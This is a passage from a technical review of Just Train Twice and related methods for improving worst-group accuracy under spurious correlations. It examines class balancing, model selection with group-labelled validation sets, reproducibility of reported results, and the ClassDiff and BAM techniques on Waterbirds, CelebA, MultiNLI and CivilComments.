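Liu and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ by worst-group validation accuracy. They tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and for CelebA also 0.00852, the share of the smallest group. The best values were 0.2 on Waterbirds, 0.00852 on CelebA, and 0.5 on MultiNLI and CivilComments. The theoretical guarantee therefore covers the worst group only on CelebA. On Waterbirds, $\alpha$ was about 17 times the share of waterbirds on land. Liu and colleagues did not report results with $\alpha$ set to the smallest group's share on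 the other datasets, so it is unclear whether the guarantee would have helped there.

### Which examples CVaR DRO upweights

In the previous section's results, CVaR DRO improved worst-group accuracy much less than JTT did. To find out why, Liu and colleagues periodically checked during training which examples were in the highest-loss fraction.

On Waterbirds, JTT's error set always contains nearly 90% of the waterbirds on land. The share in CVaR DRO's highest-loss fraction fluctuated during training and fell as low as 20%. That fraction was 20% of the training set, so at its lowest points it contained no more waterbirds on land than a random selection would have. Liu and colleagues report that waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the fraction, but the upper figure must be approximate, because the 56 images of them cannot be more than 5.8% of the 959 that $\alpha=0.2$ selects.

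On CelebA, the problem was instead that the highest-loss fraction was too small. With $\alpha=0.00852$, it contained only about 1,390 of the 162,770 training images, compared with about 14,000 in JTT's error set. Blond men made up a slightly larger share of it than of JTT's error set, but it included only 13% of them at a time, compared with nearly 95% in JTT's.

On MultiNLI, the worst group was neutral pairs with a negation, and its share of the weight kept falling during training. JTT upweighted this group more, although it made up only 2% of the error set.

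Liu and colleagues conclude that the CVaR objective may be too conservative. It guards against high loss on every possible subset of a given size, so it puts much of its weight on difficult examples from groups that need no protection. The set of examples it upweights also changed considerably during training.

### Recomputing JTT's error set

CVaR DRO differs from JTT in several ways, so the comparison alone cannot show that the changing set causes CVaR DRO's worse performance. Liu and colleagues therefore varied only how often JTT updates its error set. They trained an identification model on Waterbirds for 50 epochs and began the second round as usual. Every $K$ epochs, they replaced the error set with the final model's current mistakes. They retuned all other settings for each $K$.

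| Epochs between updates ($K$) | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| Never (standard JTT) | 86.7% | 93.3% |

Updating every 10 or 20 epochs lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 15 points. With updates every 20 epochs, it fell slightly below the 72.6% of ordinary training, eliminating JTT's benefit. Average accuracy fell too, so the frequent updates did not simply trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on another.

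Liu and colleagues write that a fixed error set "appears to be critical" on Waterbirds, but the table shows only that frequent updates did harm. Updates every 30 or 50 epochs did no harm, and the highest score in the table comes from a run with updates. That score is only 1.9 points above standard JTT, the results have no error bars, and the standard run used a first model trained for 60 epochs instead of 50.

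The infrequent updates may have had little chance to do harm. The second round lasts at most 300 epochs, which allows up to 29 updates when the error set is updated every 10 epochs ($K=10$) but only five when $K=50$. Liu and colleagues also keep the model version with the best worst-group validation accuracy. If the version kept for $K=50$ came from the first 50 epochs, it was never trained with an updated error set. The experiment covers one dataset, and accuracy did not rise steadily with $K$, since it was lower at $K=20$ than at $K=10$.

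### Why a fixed set may help

Liu and colleagues leave it to future work to explain why keeping the error set fixed seems important. One possible reason is that upweighting changes what the model's mistakes indicate. The first model relies on the background, so its mistakes help identify the minority groups. The second model trains on data in which relying on the background no longer helps, so its mistakes follow a different pattern.

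The weights could swing widely if a model used only the background. With JTT's weights on Waterbirds, the best such classifier would call every bird a waterbird, so it would misclassify all 3,682 landbirds, 95% of which are on land backgrounds. If an update upweighted the landbirds by a factor of 100, waterbirds on land would fall from 16% of the total weight to less than 0.02%. A real model would also use the birds' features, so its weights would swing less, but the share of waterbirds on land does rise and fall under CVaR DRO, which fits this pattern.

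AdaBoost also changes its weights after every round, but it has two protections against such swings. First, its weights accumulate, so earlier mistakes continue to count. In the ten-point example, the points missed in round 1 were classified correctly in round 2, but in round 3 they still had 2.3 times the weight of a point that no classifier had missed. In the recomputed version of JTT, an example returns to a weight of one as soon as the model gets it right. Second, AdaBoost keeps every earlier classifier in the vote, so a later one can concentrate on new mistakes without losing what the earlier ones learned. JTT and CVaR DRO train a single final model, which can start to misclassify examples it previously got right.

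Another possible reason is that, as Nam and colleagues found, a network's losses contain less information about the groups as ordinary training continues. A fixed error set preserves the early information, while an updated one is drawn from a model that may already have memorized many of the minority examples. The remaining mistakes could then be unusual images from any group.

Learning from Failure suggests that updating the weights during training is not harmful in itself. It recomputes them at every step, yet had higher worst-group accuracy than CVaR DRO on three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues tested. The committee method of Kim and colleagues also updates its weights during training, and it did well on the worst group of CelebA. Both methods take their weights largely from models kept deliberately biased, whereas the recomputed version of JTT uses the mistakes of the model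 it is trying to improve. The source of the mistakes may therefore matter more than how often the weights are updated.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that a fixed error set has a practical advantage, because they can use a small validation set with group labels to compare error sets and keep the one that helps the worst group most. In CVaR DRO, $\alpha$ controls only the size of the set, and the current losses determine which examples it contains.

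## How much of the gain comes from balancing the classes

A first model that has learned little tends to predict the common class, so most of its mistakes are on examples from the rare class. Upweighting those mistakes gives the rare class more weight, which anyone can do from the class labels without training a first model. If this effect explains the improvement, *Just Train Twice* does not need to find minority groups.

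A group's share of the total training weight is its class's share multiplied by the group's share within that class. Class balancing changes only the first factor, so the two effects can be separated. The table shows both factors for the worst group in each dataset, before and after upweighting. The shares are approximate because they are calculated from the error-set figures and upweight factors that Liu and colleagues report.

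| Dataset | Worst group | Class's share of all weight | Group's share within its class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 23% → 64% | 5% → 25% |
| CelebA | blond men | 15% → 72% | 6% → 11% |
| MultiNLI | neutral pairs with negation | 33% → 35% | 3% → 5% |
| CivilComments | toxic comments that mention Christians | 11% → 42% | 8% → 8% |

On CivilComments, the whole effect of upweighting comes from the change in the class's share, while on MultiNLI almost none of it does. On CelebA, upweighting multiplies the class's share by about 4.8 and the share of men within the class by about 1.9. On Waterbirds, it multiplies the class's share by 2.8 and the minority group's share within the class by 5.0.

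### The error set on CivilComments

Toxic comments make up 11.3% of the CivilComments training data. An error set containing exactly the toxic comments would therefore have an enrichment of $1/0.113\approx 8.8$ for each toxic group. The actual enrichments are only slightly lower, between 8.48 and 8.58.

An enrichment of 8.5 means that about 96% of the error set is toxic. The set is about as large as the toxic class, so it contains about 96% of all toxic comments. This assumes that toxic comments that mention no identity behave like the others. The first model therefore classified nearly every comment as non-toxic.

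Such an error set contains very little information about the shortcut. ERM's accuracy is 74.6% on both toxic and non-toxic comments that mention Black people. A link between identities and toxicity would harm the non-toxic group, yet its enrichment is only 0.07, compared with 8.53 for the toxic group. Among the toxic groups, ERM's accuracy ranges from 57.4% to 74.6%, but enrichment is almost the same. Among the non-toxic groups, those on which ERM does worse tend to have slightly higher enrichment, but all of these figures are below 0.1, too low to affect the weights much.

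With the chosen upweight factor of 6, the second round is close to ordinary class balancing, which would use a factor of 7.8. Class balancing also largely balances the groups here. If toxic and non-toxic comments each have half of the weight, each of the four groups formed by toxicity and any mention of an identity has between 19% and 31% of the total. This may be why Liu and colleagues found that balancing the labels does about as well as group DRO on this dataset. The 69.3% that *Just Train Twice* reached on CivilComments is therefore weak evidence that the method can find groups.

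### Upweighting only the bias-conflicting examples

Liu and colleagues also tried the opposite of class balancing, using the true group labels to upweight all bias-conflicting examples and nothing else. This did much worse than upweighting the error set, even though the error set contains many other images.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% |
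| Upweighting the true bias-conflicting examples | 75.9% | 57.2% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% |

On Waterbirds, this baseline does not change the class imbalance. Waterbirds are 23% of the bias-conflicting images and 23% of the others, so they keep 23% of the weight whatever the upweight factor. A factor of 19 would make the background useless for predicting the class, but landbirds would still have more than three times the total weight of waterbirds.

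On CelebA, the baseline makes the class imbalance worse. Nearly all of the bias-conflicting examples are non-blond women, so 98% of the extra weight goes to the largest group, which ERM already classifies well. As the upweighting factor grows, blond people's share of the total weight falls from 15% towards 2%.

The result shows that weakening the shortcut is not enough if the rare class stays rare. It does not mean that a model's mistakes are more useful than group labels. As Liu and colleagues point out, someone with the labels could weight each of the four groups separately, and earlier work had done much better that way.

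### Removing and replacing error-set images

When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, the score on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. This looks like further support for the class-balance explanation. These images agree with the shortcut, so upweighting them can't help by discouraging the model from using it, but removing them reduces the waterbirds' share of the weight from 64% to about 35%.

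But the removal also changes what the background predicts. Waterbirds' share of the weight falls from 67% to about 13% among birds on water, but stays at 56% among birds on land. The background is again a useful clue, but in reverse, because water now suggests a landbird. Some of the six lost points may come from this reversed shortcut rather than from class imbalance. Even after the removal, worst-group accuracy was eight points above ERM's.

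The replacement experiments seem to give conflicting evidence about whether the particular images matter. Replacing each image with a random one from the same group lowered performance by only 0.7 points, but replacing the bias-aligned images with random bias-aligned ones lowered it much more.

The first replacement keeps the number of images from each of the four groups, while the second keeps only the numbers of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images, so the number in each class can change. Nearly all of the error set's 140 or so bias-aligned images are waterbirds, and a random replacement of the second kind exchanges about 100 of them for landbirds.

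The next table gives the resulting share of weight for waterbirds, calculated from the error set's composition with an upweight factor of 100. The appendix shows most of its accuracies only in a chart, so the last column describes them in words.

| Replacement | Waterbirds' share of weight | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 86.7% |
| Every image, from the same group | 64% | 86.0% |
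| Bias-conflicting images, from either class | 57% | slightly lower |
| Bias-aligned images, from either class | 30% | significantly lower |
| Both kinds, from either class | 23% | low |
| Every image, from the whole training set | 23% | low |

Accuracy falls as the waterbirds' share falls, which reconciles the two results. The fifth row is the most informative because accuracy is still low even though the bias-conflicting images keep 39% of the weight, as in the original error set. On Waterbirds, then, both the rarer class and the bias-conflicting images need extra weight. Liu and colleagues warn that they kept the other settings fixed in some of these experiments, so retuning might recover part of the loss.

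### Class balancing as a competitor

Idrissi and colleagues (2021) tested the rival explanation more directly by training with no first model and balancing the classes by either reweighting or subsampling. *Reweighting* changes how often each example is drawn, so that every class is equally common in a batch on average. *Subsampling* discards examples from the larger classes before training until all classes are the same size. They also balanced groups in the same two ways, which requires group labels for the training data.

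Every method was tuned on each dataset by trying 50 random combinations of settings, with five runs per combination. The combination and epoch to keep were chosen using a validation set with group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy with the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% ± 1.0 | 79.7% ± 3.7 | 67.6% ± 1.2 | 61.3% ± 2.0 | 73.5% |
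| JTT | 85.6% ± 0.2 | 75.6% ± 7.7 | 67.5% ± 1.9 | 67.8% ± 1.6 | 74.1% |
| Class reweighting | 86.1% ± 0.7 | 82.9% ± 2.2 | 68.0% ± 1.9 | 67.5% ± 0.6 | 76.2% |
| Class subsampling | 82.4% ± 1.7 | 79.9% ± 3.3 | 64.9% ± 1.4 | 51.2% ± 3.0 | 69.6% |
| Group reweighting | 87.6% ± 1.6 | 84.3% ± 1.8 | 69.6% ± 1.0 | 72.0% ± 1.9 | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | 89.1% ± 1.1 | 85.6% ± 2.3 | 68.9% ± 0.8 | 71.8% ± 1.4 | 78.8% |
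| Group DRO | 87.1% ± 3.4 | 86.9% ± 1.1 | 78.0% ± 0.7 | 69.9% ± 1.2 | 80.5% |

Class reweighting matched or beat JTT everywhere except CivilComments, where it gained 6.2 points over ERM and JTT gained 6.5. These similar gains closely fit the composition of the error set. Class reweighting also needed about half the computing time per epoch.

Class reweighting beat JTT by 2.1 points on average, too small a lead to rank the two. Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the methods without group labels, except that class subsampling did worse on CivilComments. The MultiNLI results suggest how large chance differences can be. Class subsampling removes only 309 of the 206,175 training pairs there, because the three classes are nearly equal in size, yet it scored 2.7 points below ERM.

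The comparison may also put JTT at a disadvantage, because it has two more settings to tune than ERM. For the image datasets, Idrissi and colleagues drew 50 combinations of settings for each method, from 105 possible combinations for ERM and 1,890 for JTT, so they searched JTT's options much less thoroughly. On Waterbirds, the combination they kept for JTT had a high learning rate and a weak penalty on large parameters, almost the reverse of Liu and colleagues' choice. A first model trained that way for 40 epochs or more would probably fit nearly all of the training images and leave few mistakes to upweight, which would explain why JTT and ERM scored almost the same.

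Even so, the table shows a limit to how much any method of finding groups could add on these benchmarks. Reweighting with perfect group labels improved on class reweighting by 1.4 to 1.6 points on three of the datasets and by 4.5 points on CivilComments. A method that has to guess the groups would have trouble doing better.

### Class balancing over long training

How well class balancing works depends on how long the model trains. In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues trained class-balanced models without early stopping and got a worst-group accuracy of 67.2% on CelebA and 61.4% on the four-group version of CivilComments. For class reweighting with early stopping, they list 76.8% and 78.9%.

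LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, traced the low figures to the method of balancing. They trained networks until the training loss was close to zero and compared subsampling with two methods that keep all the data. One draws examples from the rare class more often, as Idrissi and colleagues' reweighting does, and the other multiplies the loss on those examples. With both of these methods, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments peaked and then collapsed, ending no higher than it did without class balancing.

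Their explanation is that the network memorizes the small group within the rare class. In CelebA, a network trained on balanced batches sees each blond person about 67 times in 20 epochs and each non-blond person about 12 times, and there are few enough blond men for it to memorize them. Stopping early seemed to prevent the collapse, which helps explain why Idrissi and colleagues, who kept the best epoch, got better results.

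Subsampling avoids the repetition, but its effect depends on whether the common class contains a small group. In CelebA, the common class is split almost evenly between men and women, so it has no small group to lose, and all 1,387 blond men are kept. Subsampling was the best method there, at 74.1%. In Waterbirds, the common class contains a small group, the 184 landbirds on water. Reducing the landbirds by a factor of 3.3 leaves only about 56 of these images, and worst-group accuracy falls. Idrissi and colleagues had advised against class subsampling in general, but these results support it for datasets like CelebA.

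LaBonte and colleagues then combined the two approaches. Their *mixture balancing* first discards part of the larger class, down to a ratio such as 2 to 1, and then draws from the smaller class more often to balance the two. At 2 to 1, about 111 landbirds on water remain in Waterbirds, and each waterbird appears twice as often as each landbird instead of 3.3 times. Mixture balancing gave the highest worst-group accuracy of the class-balancing methods on Waterbirds (81.1% at 2 to 1) and CivilComments (77.6% at 3 to 1).

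JTT assumes that the worst group starts out badly and improves with training, so that an early model's mistakes can be used to find it. With class-balanced batches on CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy instead falls as training continues. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that methods with JTT's assumption may be justified only with appropriate class balancing. This does not directly contradict the original results, because JTT trains its first model on unbalanced classes. But its second round on CelebA repeats some examples 50 times, far more than class balancing would, so the same memorization could make its results depend on when training stops.

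Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that balancing the groups does not prevent the collapse. They trained whole networks with true group labels and either drew examples from small groups more often or multiplied the loss on those examples. Worst-group accuracy again fell sharply on CelebA and CivilComments, so repetition seems to cause the problem, whichever examples are repeated. Subsampling by group worked well on Waterbirds, where subsampling by class had failed.

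Hill and colleagues describe class balancing as a partial form of group balancing, since every group lies within a class. How closely it balances the groups depends on the dataset. With equal class weights, the smallest group has 19% of the total weight on CivilComments but only about 3% on CelebA and Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, class balancing lowers the share of landbirds on water from 3.8% to 2.5%. They also compared whole networks trained with balanced classes to networks whose last layer they had retrained on group-balanced data. The networks with the retrained layer had consistently higher worst-group accuracy.

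### Where the class explanation fails

Class balancing cannot explain an improvement on MultiNLI, because each class already has a third of the training pairs. JTT makes the classes slightly less equal, raising contradictions to about 37% of the weight and lowering entailments to about 28%, as calculated from its error set. Liu and colleagues still reported that worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 72.6%. The worst group has 1,148 test pairs, which gives each figure a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so chance in the choice of test pairs is unlikely to explain all of the gain.

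Idrissi and colleagues found no gain, with JTT scoring 67.5% and ERM 67.6%, and other reruns found a smaller gain than the original. The first model's optimizer may be one reason. Liu and colleagues trained that model with plain gradient descent, which left many mistakes to upweight. Idrissi and colleagues report using AdamW for their language models, and it would probably have left far fewer.

Their other results suggest that simple balancing generally works poorly on MultiNLI. Even with true group labels, reweighting and subsampling reached only 69.6% and 68.9%, while group DRO reached 78.0%. Idrissi and colleagues think this is because the shortcut is mild. Only 7% of the training pairs have a negation in the second sentence, so a classifier must learn other features anyway. Subsampling by group removes the shortcut but keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Group DRO can instead learn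 from all of them, adjusting the groups' weights during training.

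## How much depends on a validation set with group labels

JTT trains its two models without group labels, but Liu and colleagues used group labels in the validation set to decide which of many trained models to keep. When they made that choice without group labels, JTT lost its advantage over ordinary training on the two image datasets where they tested this.

### What the group labels decide

For each dataset, Liu and colleagues had to choose the length $T$ of the first round, the upweight factor $\lambda$, the learning rate, the penalty on large parameters, and the epoch at which to stop the second round. For the language datasets, they also chose an optimizer for each round. They trained models with different combinations $h$ of these settings, measured each model's accuracy on every group in the validation set, and kept the combination

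$$h^*=\arg\max_h\;\min_g\;\text{Acc}_g^{\text{val}}(f_h).$$

The group labels affect only the choice among trained models, not the weight of any training example, but there are many models to choose from. On Waterbirds, three pairs of learning rate and penalty and three values of $T$ make nine combinations for each upweight factor. The second round can stop at any of up to 300 epochs, which gives up to 2,700 candidates per upweight factor.

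The choice of settings depends on few examples. LaBonte and colleagues list 133 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set and 182 blond men in the CelebA validation set. If a model is about 85% accurate on a group of that size, the measured accuracy has a sampling error of about three percentage points. That is precise enough to reject bad settings, but not to rank several good ones.

### Selecting by average accuracy

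Liu and colleagues repeated the model selection using average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table gives the worst-group test accuracy of the models selected with each criterion.

| Method | Waterbirds, selected by average | Waterbirds, selected by worst group | CelebA, selected by average | CelebA, selected by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
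| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When models are selected by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, JTT's worst-group accuracy falls by 24 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. All three methods then do worse than ERM selected by worst-group accuracy, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. On these datasets, using group labels to select an ordinary model worked better than using any of these methods without group labels.

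This does not show that the methods are worse than ERM when neither uses group labels, because Liu and colleagues did not report ERM selected by average accuracy. The closest substitute is the ERM result from Sagawa and colleagues, who trained until the network fitted every example and got 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. JTT selected by average accuracy scores within three points of these results, so upweighting the error set seems to have hardly helped with these settings.

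### Why average accuracy picks the wrong settings

Blond men are only 0.9% of the CelebA validation set. Raising accuracy on them from ERM's 47.2% to JTT's 81.1% would add 0.3 points to average accuracy. A loss of 0.4 points on non-blond people, who make up 85% of the set, would cancel that gain. JTT's average accuracy on CelebA is 7.6 points below ERM's, so choosing a model by average accuracy would rule out the one that does best on blond men.

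Liu and colleagues found that selecting by average accuracy typically led to a weaker penalty and more training epochs. Both let a network fit the common groups more closely and memorize the rare examples, and this memorization barely lowers average accuracy.

A weak penalty can harm JTT twice, because its two models share the same learning rate and penalty. The first model may then make few mistakes for JTT to upweight, which may be why JTT's scores with average selection are so close to those of Sagawa and colleagues' ERM networks.

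The penalty cannot explain every drop in the table. For Learning from Failure on Waterbirds, selecting by worst-group accuracy already gave the weakest of the three penalties, so the fall from 78.0% to 44.1% must have another cause, such as the stopping epoch or the setting $q$, which controls how strongly the first network favors easy examples.

### Sensitivity to the length of the first round

JTT did well on Waterbirds when the first round of training lasted 40 to 60 epochs, and worse when it was shorter or longer.

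Li, Liu and Hu (2023) tested longer first rounds in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*. Their method, BAM, deliberately makes the first model more biased, but they also tested it without this feature. That version is nearly the same as JTT, except that the second round continues training the first model instead of starting a new one. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 87.1% at best, but 82.2% after a first round of 80 epochs, 75.2% after 100 and 68.9% after 120, which is below ERM's 72.6%. Doubling the first round from 60 to 120 epochs could thus remove the whole benefit.

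The best length for the first round also differs greatly between datasets, so a search range that suits one may exclude the best value for another. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, list a search range for JTT in which the first round takes between 20% and 80% of all training steps. With their 30,000 steps on CelebA and batches of at least 64 images, the first round lasts at least 2.4 epochs. Liu and colleagues chose a single epoch and a learning rate no more than a tenth of the lowest in this search. The search therefore cannot find the settings that worked best in the original experiments, which could partly explain a low score for JTT.

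### Reruns of the method

The table compares the original JTT results with those of two other teams that trained JTT themselves and selected models by worst-group validation accuracy. The second row is from Idrissi and colleagues' comparison with class balancing, and LaBonte and colleagues quote that row's figures for the first three datasets.

| Source | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
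|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.6% ± 0.2 | 75.6% ± 7.7 | 67.5% ± 1.9 | 67.8% ± 1.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 86.8% ± 1.6 | 78.7% ± 1.2 | 68.1% ± 0.9 | 77.7% ± 1.7 |

Only the Waterbirds result is stable. On CelebA, both reruns scored lower than the original, by 2.4 and 5.5 points. But Li and colleagues' version had a higher average accuracy there (91.3% compared with 88.0%), so it may have traded accuracy on the worst group for accuracy on the common ones.

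On MultiNLI, neither rerun improved on the 67.5% to 68% that ERM reaches. The optimizer is unlikely to fully explain this. Idrissi and colleagues used AdamW, which might have left too few mistakes to upweight, but Li and colleagues trained their first model with plain gradient descent for two epochs, as in the original experiments, and still got only 68.1%. Li and colleagues also used an upweight factor of 4 instead of 6, but that change seems too small to account for a difference of 4.5 points. The original gain on MultiNLI may depend on details that are hard to reproduce.

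Li and colleagues followed the published code and report a much higher score on CivilComments than the original, but this is probably not a real improvement. They describe the dataset's four broad groups, while Liu and colleagues scored their models on the 16 narrow ones. If Li and colleagues scored theirs on the four broad groups, a higher score is expected.

Li and colleagues also found different best upweight factors for JTT than the original paper did: 140 rather than 100 on Waterbirds, 70 rather than 50 on CelebA, and 4 rather than 6 on the two language datasets. Someone with a new dataset would have to search again, using new group labels, instead of copying these values.

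### How many labeled examples are enough

Liu and colleagues tested whether a smaller validation set would be enough, and Li and colleagues did the same for BAM on Waterbirds. The numbers of waterbirds on land and blond men in the table are estimates that assume the set was reduced at random.

| Share of the validation set | Waterbirds on land | JTT on Waterbirds | BAM on Waterbirds | Blond men | JTT on CelebA |
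|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 133 | 86.7% | 89.8% | 182 | 81.1% |
| 1/5 | about 27 | 84.0% | 89.1% | about 36 | 81.1% |
| 1/10 | about 13 | 86.9% | 88.4% | about 18 | 81.1% |
| 1/20 | about 7 | 76.0% | 86.2% | about 9 | 82.2% |

JTT's accuracy on Waterbirds drops when the validation set is reduced to one twentieth of its size, or about 60 images. Liu and colleagues report this drop for CelebA in their table caption, but the numbers and the main text both show it for Waterbirds.

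About nine blond men were enough on CelebA, which is surprising because each one changes the measured accuracy by 11 points. The repeated score of 81.1% suggests that the search kept choosing the same model. When the lists of settings are short and some settings are much worse than others, even a rough measurement can identify a good one. A wider search would include more models that score well on nine images by luck. Liu and colleagues do not report repeating the experiment with other subsets. JTT did better on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set than with a fifth, so chance plays some part.

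In many applications, even the full validation set would contain very few minority examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) creates this situation on purpose. Most of its datasets have 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the shortcut is as strong in the validation set as in the training set. In one version, 2% of each class conflicts with the shortcut, which leaves eight training images and two validation images in each minority group.

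The measured accuracy on a group with two validation images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If one model is 80% accurate on the group and another is 60% accurate, and their errors are independent, the worse model will match or beat the better one about 54% of the time. Delzer and Bender selected models by the average accuracy over the four groups. This is less sensitive to a single image than the worst group's accuracy, but one minority image still changes the average by 12.5 points.

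They conclude that selecting models and tuning settings in this way is unreliable because there are so few minority examples. They tested group DRO and several correction methods but not JTT. JTT should have the same problem, though, because it has more settings to tune than ERM and depends on the same kind of measurement. They also argue that earlier evaluations, including those of Sagawa and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues, used validation sets with plenty of minority examples and so overestimate how robust the methods are in practice.

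Delzer and Bender also tried to produce group labels automatically by clustering maps of the image regions that a network relied on. This worked poorly when the features were complex or the groups differed greatly in size, so the method is least reliable when minority examples are scarce.

### Selecting by the difference between classes

Li and colleagues propose a criterion that needs only class labels, which every validation set already has. With $C$ classes, they compute the average difference in accuracy between pairs of classes,

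$$\text{ClassDiff}=\frac{1}{\binom{C}{2}}\sum_{1\le i<j\le C}\big|\text{Acc}(\text{class } i)-\text{Acc}(\text{class } j)\big|,$$

and select the model for which it is smallest. With two classes, this is simply the difference between their accuracies. Three classes with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% have differences of 10, 20 and 10 points, for an average of 13.3.

A model with equal accuracy on all groups must also have equal accuracy on all classes, because a class's accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies of its groups. More generally, if all group accuracies lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other, so do all class accuracies, and ClassDiff is at most $\varepsilon$.

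The next table gives worst-group test accuracy for both methods under each criterion, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Selected by | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | worst-group accuracy | 86.8% | 78.7% | 68.1% | 77.7% |
| JTT | ClassDiff | 87.1% | 75.4% | 66.5% | 77.7% |
| BAM | worst-group accuracy | 89.2% | 83.5% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| BAM | ClassDiff | 89.1% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 79.3% |

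The largest loss from giving up group labels is 3.4 points, whereas JTT lost 41 points on CelebA when Liu and colleagues selected by average accuracy. For BAM on Waterbirds, ClassDiff on the full validation set did slightly better than group labels on a tenth of it (89.1% versus 88.4%).

Li and colleagues also varied the sizes of the classes and groups in a new version of Waterbirds and in a dataset that combines pictures of vehicles with handwritten digits. They report that worst-group accuracy rose as ClassDiff fell in all 108 of these experiments.

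The results still depend partly on group labels, however. For the image datasets, Li and colleagues kept the learning rates and penalties from the original JTT experiments, where Liu and colleagues had chosen them using group labels. ClassDiff therefore selected only the remaining settings and the stopping epoch, and could not have chosen the weak penalties that average accuracy tends to favor.

### When equal classes hide unequal groups

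A small ClassDiff is necessary for equal group accuracies, but it does not guarantee them. Suppose each of two classes has 950 bias-aligned and 50 bias-conflicting validation examples, and the choice is between these two classifiers:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1, bias-aligned | 98% | 92% |
| Class 1, bias-conflicting | 10% | 88% |
| Class 2, bias-aligned | 98% | 90% |
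| Class 2, bias-conflicting | 10% | 84% |
| Accuracy on class 1 | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Accuracy on class 2 | 93.6% | 89.7% |
| ClassDiff | 0 points | 2.1 points |
| Average accuracy | 93.6% | 90.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 10% | 84% |

Classifier A relies on the shortcut, but the shortcut lowers accuracy equally in both classes, so ClassDiff is zero and the criterion selects A. Selecting by average accuracy also gives A.

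Something similar happens with real models. Liu and colleagues' group accuracies for ERM on Waterbirds imply a test accuracy of 86.3% for landbirds and about 84.5% for waterbirds, so ClassDiff is less than two points even though accuracy on the worst group is only 72.6%. On CelebA, their ERM model classifies about 97% of non-blond people correctly but only 86% of blond people, so ClassDiff is about 11 points. The criterion detects the problem on CelebA because the model's error rate is much higher on the rare class than on the common one.

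ClassDiff can also be small for a useless model, because a classifier that guesses at random between two classes is about 50% accurate on each. Li and colleagues found a related problem on Waterbirds, where ClassDiff could fluctuate strongly after the first 30 epochs even though the model was not learning anything useful. They therefore ignored any epoch at which ClassDiff had changed by more than 10 percentage points since the previous one.

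*Worst-class accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever class the model handles worst, avoids this second problem because it rejects a model that does badly on every class. It also needs only class labels, and it can never be lower than worst-group accuracy:

$$\min_g \text{Acc}_g\;\le\;\min_c \text{Acc}_c.$$

A low worst-class accuracy therefore proves that some group does badly, but a high one doesn't rule this out. In the example above, worst-class accuracy is 93.6% for classifier A and 89.7% for classifier B, so choosing by this criterion also gives the wrong classifier.

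Either criterion can detect less when the minority group is a smaller share of its class. Blond men make up 6% of the blond people in the CelebA validation set, so if accuracy on them fell from 80% to 50%, accuracy on the class would fall by only 1.8 points. In the Waterbirds validation set, half of all waterbirds are on land, so the same fall would lower the class's accuracy by 15 points. Class accuracy is more informative there because Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds within each class, which required knowing the groups. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a validation set balanced by group as another form of the same assumption.

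## Later ways of finding the minority examples

JTT works only if the first model stops training before it memorizes the minority examples. Later methods keep the two rounds of training but find these examples using signals that depend less on when the first round stops. Some of them also avoid tuning with group labels.

### Offsets that absorb the hard labels

BAM (short for "bias amplification"), the method of Li and colleagues, gives the first network a way to fit hard examples without learning from them. Each training example $i$ has its own list of adjustable numbers $b_i$, one per class, which training adds to the network's output:

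$$R_1(\theta,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i)+\lambda b_i,\;y_i\big).$$

These offsets start at zero, and gradient descent adjusts them together with the network's parameters $\theta$. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets their strength (it is not JTT's upweight factor), and $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary training.

Suppose the network gives a waterbird on land a score of 1 for "waterbird" and 3 for "landbird". The probability of the correct class is then 0.12, so the image pushes the network to change with a strength of 0.88. Once the scaled offset $\lambda b_i$ has grown to $+2$ for "waterbird" and $-2$ for "landbird", the combined scores are 3 and 1, and the push falls to 0.12. The loss is now low, even though the network's own score is still higher for "landbird". The offset for a waterbird on water stays small, because the network soon fits that image without it.

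The full method has four steps:

1. Train the network and the offsets together for $T$ epochs.
2. Remove the offsets and collect every training example that the network alone misclassifies.
3. Continue training the same network, with each example in this error set repeated $\mu$ times.
4. Keep the version with the highest worst-group validation accuracy or, without group labels, the smallest difference in accuracy between classes.

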